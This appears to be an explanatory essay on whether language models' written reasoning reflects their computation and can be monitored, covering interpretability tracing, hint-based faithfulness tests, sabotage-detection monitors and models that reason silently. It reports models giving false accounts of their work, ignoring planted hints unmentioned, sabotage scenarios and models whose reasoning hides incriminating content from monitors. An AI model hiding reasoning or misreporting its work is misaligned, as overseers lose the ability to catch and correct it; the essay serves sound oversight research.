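*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a substitute model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they could then graph how the features influence one another and the answer.

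One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorized the connection from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

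So the middle step existed and the answer depended on it, as one would expect if large models can sometimes combine two known facts without writing out the step. But the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model was using a general route and a memorized association at the same time, and for this question both led to Austin. The example does not show which would determine the answer if they led to different ones, which an overseer would need to know about a new case.

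Tracing also leaves out a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, so every graph is a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. The method also does not explain the model's attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. A graph can therefore show what the model did with a phrase in the prompt without showing why it attended to that phrase.

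These gaps matter more for claims that something is absent from the model than for claims that it is present. The Sacramento experiment is solid evidence that the route through Texas exists, while a graph with no sign of a hidden motive would be much weaker evidence that there is none.

### How the model said it added 36 and 59

The same team traced how the model added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and got "near 92". The other handled only the last digits, using a memorized entry that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

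The method doesn't involve carrying, but it still gives the right total for any pair of two-digit numbers, as long as the estimate is within 4 of the true sum. That makes it better than the invented heuristics that got 47 + 24 wrong. Longer numbers would presumably need a more precise estimate or an additional mechanism.

Part of this method is surprisingly general. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that contain no sums. One of these texts cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model was about to write the year of publication, 1995, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. The model had learned the table entry once and could apply it to journals and astronomical measurements as well as arithmetic. Such reuse across different content is a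 large part of following a rule, even though what the model reuses is a memorized fact.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again with this longer prompt and found the same estimates and last-digit features as before.

Every line of the model's explanation is correct arithmetic, but the explanation doesn't describe how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the adjustment of its connections. Nothing in that process would make its explanation match its method.

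The model gave its answer before explaining it, so the explanation was not a chain of thought as defined here. If it had written out the columns first, the written 1 might well have contributed to the answer. The example shows that a model can give a false account of its own computation without any apparent motive, and that checking the account for errors won't reveal that the model computed the answer differently.

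Lindsey and colleagues also traced some reasoning that came before the answer. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the graph showed it doing so. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In a third case, the user said they had got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written working changed to match it, but changing the suggestion in the square-root problem had no such effect.

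### Planting a hint

Tracing takes expert effort, and for most prompts it fails, so most researchers test faithfulness from the outside. One common test gives a model a multiple-choice question, then gives it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges this:

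faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar biases changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025, testing two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

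Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

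The rate depended on the kind of hint and the judging method. Young judged the same cases again using keyword rules and sent the unclear ones to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint consisted of | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
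| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor probably arises because the two judges applied different standards. The keyword rule counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model that mentions the opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds satisfies only the keyword rule. Both standards are reasonable, but an overseer would make very different decisions based on a rate of 54 percent than on one of 97 percent.

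Young advises caution about the absolute figures. The ranking of the models isn't very stable either, although Young describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4 and first according to the other method, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth. Seed-1.6-Flash came last both times, so the test does seem able to identify a model that rarely acknowledges hints.

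DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, compared with 39 percent in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model, so the higher score does not by itself show progress. The newer DeepSeek model scored higher than R1 under the same conditions, which is better evidence of improvement, at least within that company's models.

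The test can also wrongly label a model unfaithful. If a model changes its answer for an unrelated reason and happens to choose the hinted option, it will be counted as influenced by the hint and marked unfaithful for not mentioning it. The test covers only influences that researchers plant. For example, a model that always mentions a professor's hint might never mention that it prefers the longest option.

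How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on whether the tester checks its reasoning or its final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young describes this gap as systematic suppression, but some of it may be brevity, since there is little reason for a multiple-choice answer to recount everything that led to it. Either way, a reader who sees only final answers will miss most of the acknowledgments.

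### Tampering with the text and predicting from it

Another test is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the model's answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the wording. Suppose that, partway through a longer sum, a model writes that 7 + 8 is 15 and a tester changes the 15 to 16. If the final total goes up by 1, the model was using the written number. If the total stays the same, the model may not have used it. Lanham's team found that the effect of the text varied a great deal between tasks, so a model's answers may depend heavily on its written reasoning for one kind of problem and very little for another.

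However, the answer may stay the same either because the model didn't use the text or because it detected the mistake and corrected it. The second explanation has become more likely as models have got better at checking their work.

A third method ignores the internal process altogether and asks whether the stated reasons help someone predict what the model will do next. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, showed other language models a question and the answer that a reasoning model had given. These predictors then had to guess its answer to a similar question, first without and then with its original reasoning. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

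gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the reasoning and 80 percent with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33 percent. The three models in the study started with gains of 29.8 to 38.4 percent, so their reasoning was informative but left most of the uncertainty unresolved.

Explanations cannot remove all of that uncertainty, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If it gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60 percent of the time. With this inconsistency, even an ideal predictor could have achieved a gain of only 64 to 73 percent.

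The study mainly tested what happens when developers train models to reason in fewer tokens, which makes them cheaper to run. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions tested. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, one method cut the reasoning by about 70 percent and roughly halved the gain, from 38.4 to around 21 percent. Most of the loss came from the models answering less consistently, rather than from the shorter text leaving out important reasons. Across the 15 versions, the change in gain correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with the change in length (0.46). One version of Qwen3-8B reasoned in 65 percent fewer tokens and became slightly easier to predict. Planted influences also mostly remained detectable from the shorter text.

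An overseer reads a model's reasons to know what to expect from it. An erratic model could describe each decision truthfully and still decide differently the next time, so its reasons are of little use for predicting its behavior. Although it may seem odd, it can therefore make sense to call a model less faithful when it becomes erratic.

More worryingly, even before any efficiency training, reading the reasoning made the predictors 2 to 3 percentage points worse when the model's answer changed between the original question and the similar one. The reasoning was least helpful in these cases, where an overseer would most want a warning. In one example, a model dismissed a patient's genetic risk as minor, then changed its answer for a patient who differed only in genetic risk.

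### Search records from the wrong maze

These tests assume that the written steps mean to the model roughly what they mean to a reader. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, set out to check this with small models that they trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, the models had to write a record of a search by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

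*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns. A cell 4 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, gets 4 + 5 = 9. Each line of the record has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a model's record is a valid search. Nobody can do that for ordinary reasoning in English.

Models trained only on valid records sometimes wrote an invalid record and then gave a correct path. The researchers next trained models on mismatched records, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct records, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning improved the paths without consistently improving the records, and the length of a record had little to do with how much searching the maze required.

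A record of a search through the wrong maze can't help anyone solve the right one, so the models trained on swapped records must have worked out the path without relying on what the records meant. Valmeekam and colleagues had found that training on valid records greatly improved performance over training on paths alone. The swapped-record result shows that this improvement isn't enough to conclude that the models were using the search, though that would have been the natural interpretation.

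In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against treating a model's written steps as thought. They say that readable steps create false confidence, and that researchers waste effort measuring a model's "thinking" by the length of its output. They particularly criticize the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported, in which a model wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly understood something. They argue that a person who says "aha" is reporting a change of mind, but a model has no internal state to change, and the only difference at its next step is one more token of input.

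That criticism goes too far, because a transformer's later steps draw on its internal activity at earlier positions as well as on the words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before the model began writing that line. Changing those features changed how the line ended. A model can therefore have something like a plan that its text has not yet revealed. But this doesn't show that a written "aha" reports such a plan, so the criticism still holds on that point.

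Kambhampati and colleagues deny that an ordinary reader can learn from the steps a model writes how it reached its answer. Critics could easily overlook the limits of this claim. It doesn't cover summaries written after the fact, or the commands a model sends to software tools, which must mean something outside the model to work. Kambhampati and colleagues also don't deny that the steps may be useful to the model.

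### When the text does carry the work

The maze experiments show that a model's written steps can be useless as an account of its computation, but they are weaker evidence that the steps usually are. With swapped records, the text contained no information about the maze being solved, so training could only produce a model that didn't rely on it. By contrast, a model trained with rewards can benefit from writing text that helps it solve the problem. Mazes of this size may also be small enough to solve without written steps, which is not true of every problem.

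In other experiments, models depended on what they wrote. On Atom-Task, the model did much worse on long problems when its steps left out the current string, which would be hard to explain if the steps' content were irrelevant. Korbak and colleagues' argument about working memory still applies to long problems.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) show in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* that different models often take the same meaning from the same written reasoning. They gave one model's reasoning to another as if it were the second model's own, after a separate model had deleted any statement of the final answer. On 100 medical calculations, five models agreed with one another 25 percent of the time without shared reasoning and up to 66 percent with it. The models converged on wrong answers as well as right ones.

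The accuracy figures for two of the models are especially informative.

| Reasoning supplied | OpenThinker-7B correct | GPT-OSS-20B correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 45% |
| The model's own | 24% | 43% |
| The other model's | 44% | 26% |

GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning raised the weaker model's performance to GPT-OSS-20B's level, and the weaker model's reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-20B's performance. Purely decorative text would be unlikely to have either effect. Some of the effect may be trivial, because a model given a calculation with only the last line missing has little left to do. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the reasoning has meaning only for the model that wrote it.

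These results do not show that the reasoning was faithful. GPT-OSS-20B did as well with no reasoning as with its own, so it apparently didn't need the text that helped OpenThinker-7B so much. Similarly, students can follow a textbook proof to the right conclusion even if the mathematician who wrote it found the result by guessing.

People may be no better at noticing the difference. Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computer science and healthcare to rate reasoning from four sources. The ratings tracked accuracy less closely than they tracked how strongly the text led models to agree with each other. Four sources are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that a clear and persuasive explanation is true.

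### A true account of a crude method

In one task used by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, models predicted from medical records whether a patient had diabetes. Olmo-3-7B-Think answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99 percent of the others. Its reasoning accurately described glucose as the deciding factor, and predictors who read it achieved 76.7 percent of the possible gain. But the method it described relied almost entirely on one cue, so it would fail on patients whose records point to diabetes in some other way. A reader could foresee this failure from the reasoning.

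After efficiency training, one version of the model still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers followed glucose less closely. It answered yes 91 percent of the time for patients in the diabetic range, about half the time for those just below it, and a quarter of the time for those with normal levels. The gain from reading its reasoning fell to 11.8 percent, and the stated reason had become a poor guide to its decisions.

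Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is the reverse of the original Olmo case. Its last-digit table works across sums, citations and measurements, and combined with a good enough estimate, it gives the right total for pairs of numbers the model has never seen. Yet the model wrote out a different procedure. This mismatch doesn't mean that an overseer can't trust the model to add two-digit numbers, and confirming that Olmo really did decide by glucose wouldn't mean that its diagnoses were sound.

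## When does reading a model's reasoning still help to catch misbehaviour?

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when it hadn't, and its explanation contained no mistake that would have alerted a reader. But an overseer can still catch misbehaviour from an incomplete account of the computation if the text contains enough to reveal it. On a hard task, the model may be unable to avoid writing down some of that evidence.

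### Steps that have to be written down

A transformer's fixed stack of layers limits only steps that depend on one another. Within a layer it can do a great many things side by side, but a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to wait for a later layer or, once the layers run out, for the next token. So if a task needs a chain of *S* dependent operations, and the network can do *D* of them in one pass, the model has to write at least about

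*S* / *D* tokens

If a model can do 100 operations per pass, a chain of 10,000 operations needs at least 100 tokens. Nobody knows *S* for most real tasks, and one step of human reasoning may take several layers. The formula therefore gives a minimum and doesn't predict how much a model will write.

Korbak and colleagues argue that models need to think out loud on hard enough tasks, and that people can by default understand what the models write. The need comes from the network's design, but their claim about understanding is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text and tend to use words as people do. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy training on outcomes alone might lead a model to give its words private meanings.

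A model needs to write out its reasoning only for the hard parts of a task, and the misbehaviour may not be one of them. Suppose an agent is rewriting a company's payroll program and adds a payment that nobody asked for. The rewriting takes long reasoning, and much of it will appear in the text. But deciding to add the payment may take so little reasoning that the model can do it without writing it out. Reading the reasoning helps most when the misbehaviour itself takes a lot of working out, such as sabotage that unfolds over weeks. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks are like this, but they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

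### Text that drives an action and text that excuses it

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished between a chain of thought that is part of the computation producing the answer and one that rationalizes an answer the network reached another way. According to Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Emmons's team argued that someone watching a model at work needs monitorability more than faithfulness. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the same team showed that the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation when tasks are difficult enough.

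A model's written reasoning can affect what it does even if the model is only matching patterns. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills might get an email asking it to settle an overdue invoice today, using a new account number. The agent writes that prompt payment protects the relationship with the supplier, and pays. It may have picked up that sentence from business letters and have no general rule for deciding when to pay. But it still reads the sentence as input when it produces the payment command. If a tester replaced the sentence with one saying that new account numbers need checking, and the agent then stopped to check, that would show that its written reasons influence what it does. A monitor that read the original sentence in time could block the payment without knowing whether the agent follows any rule.

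If the network's decision to pay had been fixed before it wrote anything, the sentence would be a rationalization, and replacing it would not change the decision. The sentence might still be worth reading, because models often write down things they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this the propensity to think out loud. Monitoring that relies on this propensity can catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but harmless-looking text is then weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

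A model's reasoning may also reveal an objectionable goal before the model has acted on it. It can expose a faulty evaluation too, for example by showing that the model remembered a test item, ran into a bug in the testing software or recognized that it was taking a test. Reading the reasoning is valuable for these purposes even if the text is often incomplete, since one clear admission may be enough to prompt a closer look.

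### Can a pattern-matcher carry out a harmful plan?

According to one argument, a system that only matches patterns could not do serious harm on purpose, because such systems do badly on unfamiliar combinations and a plan to defeat a company's safeguards would be full of them. If that were right, overseers would need to check a pattern-matcher's reasoning only for mistakes.

A harmful plan can consist mostly of familiar steps, because fiction and court reports contain many descriptions of fraud, theft and sabotage. A model can extend a chain of familiar steps beyond its training, as long as each step starts from a familiar state and the model has the information it needs in view. If a step fails, an agent with software tools gets an error message and can try another. An agent can also do harm without a plan, for example by relying on a shortcut throughout and paying a fraudster because the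 email looked like an ordinary reminder.

A pattern-matcher's unreliability helps oversight mainly if someone is monitoring it, because harm may need only one success. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently and with no corrections. It will complete the plan about 0.6 percent of the time. If 500 copies of the agent attempt the plan, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but about 497 will fail. A monitor with a 1 percent chance of detecting each failed attempt would have a 99 percent chance of detecting at least one, although perhaps not before another copy had succeeded.

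The AI Security Institute mentions recent incidents, including one during its own testing, in which agents did not behave as their developers intended, whether their reasoning was pattern-matching or rule-following. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) reports that many people think OpenAI could have stopped one of these incidents, a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, much sooner if it had monitored its models' chains of thought better.

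### Measuring what a monitor can catch

The most direct way to measure monitorability is to give a monitor records of good and bad behaviour and count how many it classifies correctly. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of such tests in 2025. In some, testers change the prompt and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the model's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify how the model solved a problem, or whether its work has a property such as sabotage. They found that monitoring chains of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone, that longer chains were generally easier to monitor, and that most leading models of the time were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

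More recently, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's leading model on 37 benchmarks without letting it write out its reasoning. In two of them, the model had to look for sabotage in 263 records of agents at work. With false alarms held to 1.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra caught 54 percent of the sabotage from the agents' actions alone and 99 percent when it could also read their reasoning. The older GPT-5.5 caught 56 and 99 percent. The improvement would be smaller if the agents had reasoned less openly.

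Even with the better figure, most alarms can be false when sabotage is rare. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are sabotage. A monitor with those rates would catch about 10 and raise about 150 false alarms, so only around 6 percent of its alarms would be real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work each alarm creates. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the overseer can easily make the model try the action again. If an expert had to investigate each alarm, 150 false ones a day could be far too many.

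Testing with known misbehaviour takes a lot of resources, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a method that needs fewer. Another language model scores each chain of thought for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). These scores can show that the text is deteriorating, but they don't measure how much sabotage a monitor would miss.

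*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three causes of a poor result. The payment agent might not mention the new account number, or it might mention it in shorthand that nobody can read. In the third case, the agent states plainly that it has not checked the number, but the monitor fails to recognise why that matters. The paper describes missing information as the most acute problem, because no monitor can find information that isn't in the reasoning. The other two failures need different remedies, and longer reasoning would not help a monitor that doesn't understand it.

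### A jury that had the answer

Li and colleagues tested monitors in a setting where they should not have lacked any information they needed. They gave three open reasoning models pieces of code and asked whether each contained a security flaw, what kind it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

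The jury's grade matched the human grade for 42 percent of the analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the smallest of the three models. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched for 53 percent. The jury also fell short of this baseline on the other two models. Across all three, it caught only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses, all by DeepSeek-14B.

In one of the mistakes, the jury unanimously accepted an argument from DeepSeek-14B that the human reviewers rejected. A program measured the length of a string, reserved enough space for two copies plus an end marker, and copied the string in twice. DeepSeek-14B argued that an end marker in the middle of the string would make the measured length too short, so the copies would overflow the space. But the copying functions stop at the same marker as the measuring function, so they would copy only the part it had measured.

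The comparison with the baseline makes the jury look a little worse than it was. The baseline, which calls everything correct, matches the human grades more often than the jury does, but it is useless to an overseer because it never catches an error. The jury also gave the grade "partially correct" more than twice as often as people did, and an overseer might reasonably treat that grade as a warning. But the jury agreed only slightly with the human grades (about 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while two people given the same material agreed moderately (0.56). When Li and colleagues made the jury quote evidence from the code for each condition of the flaw, it became too strict and accepted almost nothing.

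Li and colleagues also examined DeepSeek-14B's internal activity while it reread its own analysis. From that activity, they could tell whether the analysis identified a flaw, traced the flow of data or assessed whether the flaw was exploitable. This proves little, because the analysis was part of the model's input and a classifier that read only the words did about as well. They learned more by suppressing the direction of activity associated with identifying a flaw, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed a random direction. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote was connected to how it reached its verdict. The jury still failed on this model's analyses, so its failure is no reason to call them unfaithful.

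Judging a technical argument is also harder than noticing an admission. A monitor that cannot tell whether a string will overflow may still easily catch an agent that writes that it will ignore its instructions. The result should worry an overseer most where misbehaviour would look like bad expert work, such as a security review that wrongly declares a program safe. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to be better monitors than the ones they tested.

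### Evidence for each link

Li and colleagues conclude that an overseer needs separate evidence for four properties that people often run together.

| Property | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | An overseer can see the reasoning | Access to the text, preferably in full and not as a summary |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The text reflects the computation behind the answer | Internal measurements and interventions |
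| Behavioural monitorability | A particular monitor can detect a particular behaviour | Results on new cases that beat a simple baseline |
| Mechanistic localizability | Researchers can find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour | Changes to that part that alter the behaviour predictably |

The security study's monitor failed despite some evidence for faithfulness, whereas a second study's monitor succeeded without such evidence. The second study gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions with an added claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. The model chose the endorsed option 112 times, including 48 cases in which it had answered correctly without the claim. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set as changed or unchanged answers. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the network that controlled the effect failed, perhaps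 because the effect is spread across the network or because the methods were too weak.

To distinguish such findings, Li and colleagues propose that every claim about oversight come with a statement of what its evidence supports. The statement lists the property and text examined and marks each link between the model and the monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is justified if all the links it needs are supported, only conditionally justified if one is assumed, and not justified if one is unsupported. Their example is a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant defers too readily to authority.

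| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the model to its written reasoning | Unsupported | 73 percent of the texts mention the expert, but no test tied the mention to the computation |
| From the reasoning to the answer | Assumed | Nobody altered the text to see whether the answer changed |
| From the reasoning and answer to the monitor | Supported | The monitor got all 22 cases right |

On this evidence, the university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It may assume only provisionally that the answers are based on the stated reasoning, until someone tests whether they are. It should not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

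The scheme is useful because it makes an overseer notice the untested link, but the last row of the example deserves less confidence than its label suggests. Even with 22 correct out of 22, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13 percent. The monitor also knew the correct answer to each question, which a university often wouldn't. Li and colleagues point out that a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done equally well. So the study doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped. A better test would include cases where the influenced and independent answers are the same, so that a monitor could tell them apart only by reading the reasoning.

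### Solving harder problems without writing

The argument from necessity applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, so overseers need to know how hard those tasks are. Researchers measure this with a no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon, the time a person typically needs for problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving without writing any steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated this horizon at about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that the horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

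GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was far ahead of that trend. The UK's AI Security Institute measured its silent reasoning on mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the model could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models the institute had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student at most 6 minutes. The models themselves answer much faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and gives an estimate of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade.

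That estimate depends heavily on assumed scores. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. On the short-answer tests alone, the fitted horizon was two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got 19 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well solve half of any new problems in the two-to-four-hour range, and that the data support only a figure above 8 minutes. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was also very uncertain, ranging from under a minute to about an hour.

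The raw scores are easier to interpret.

| Test, with no written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Without written reasoning, Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly, whereas earlier large models often failed to combine even two newly learned facts. It still did badly on sudoku and KenKen, where a solver usually has to try a number, follow the consequences and go back. So a time horizon in minutes is a poor guide to how well a model will do on any particular task, and a model's horizon on mathematics doesn't establish that it could silently plan a theft for as long.

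A time horizon based on 50 percent success also overstates what a model can do reliably. At 80 percent success, the central estimates for Astra were all under two minutes. An agent that must get many hard steps right in a row would still have good reason to write them down. But a model that needs to succeed only once could accept worse odds, and an agent on a long task can start a new stretch of silent reasoning at every token.

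Some of this progress comes from models getting better at predicting text. Developers measure prediction by perplexity, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after their main training stage reason better without written steps, as do models with certain changes of architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. This makes it harder to preserve monitorability by avoiding a few risky designs, because the main training stage is designed to lower perplexity.

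The formula with *S* and *D* also has a limit, because the number of dependent operations varies with the method used to solve a problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and looking up the last digit at the same time, which takes fewer successive steps than working through the columns. A model that recognizes a whole problem may need only one lookup. Pattern-matching can therefore shorten the chain of steps and leave less to read, so the case for reading is weakest for familiar kinds of misbehaviour and strongest for plans that the model has to work out from scratch.

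### Using the same layers again

A more direct way to reduce what a model has to write is to let it do more before each token. In a looped transformer, the network sends its internal results back through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Engineers also call this recurrent depth. With *k* layers and *L* rounds,

operations per token ≈ *k* × *L*

A network that runs through its 50 layers four times for each token can do about 200 operations in sequence while storing the weights of only 50 layers. The chain of 10,000 operations would then need at least 50 written tokens instead of 200. With no limit on the number of passes, there would be no minimum number of written tokens, and Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such a model might not need to put any of its reasoning into words.

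There is good reason to expect looping to help a network combine facts. Small transformers often failed at two-step questions because the second fact was missing from their later layers. A looped network runs its early layers again, so a fact stored there is still available for the second step. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese article on the design, cites a 2025 Google paper finding that *k* layers used *L* times came close to an ordinary network of *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks. The article also describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that matched one with about 50 billion when it looped enough times. Both results concern reasoning in general, so they are only indirect evidence that looping helps with new combinations of known parts.

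GPT-6 Astra may work this way. The Information, a technology news site, reported that it does, citing an anonymous source, and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this could be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but said the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". At twice the depth, a long chain of operations would still need at least half as many written tokens as before, which supports his view that Astra has to write down much of its reasoning on hard tasks. But models' silent reasoning has improved far more than twofold since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, so they must have become much better at using their depth, and a limit on depth alone would not have prevented this.

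OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra's reasoning was less useful for catching misbehaviour than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Models are also increasingly able to shape their reasoning text when told to.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, doubts that looping is to blame. In 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of his article, he argues that a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and so has less to revisit. He notes that one version of GPT-5.6 needed 80 percent more tokens than another to perform about as well, and that nobody called the briefer one harder to interpret. He is right that no published evidence ties the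 decline to looping. But brevity can't be the whole explanation either, because Astra was usually harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as its predecessor. The Stack quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

Developers may be able to restore some lost monitorability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models to write more informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training, especially as models get better at reasoning silently. Such training would also have to counteract an incentive to leave steps out, because writing out a step doesn't help a model that can do it silently.

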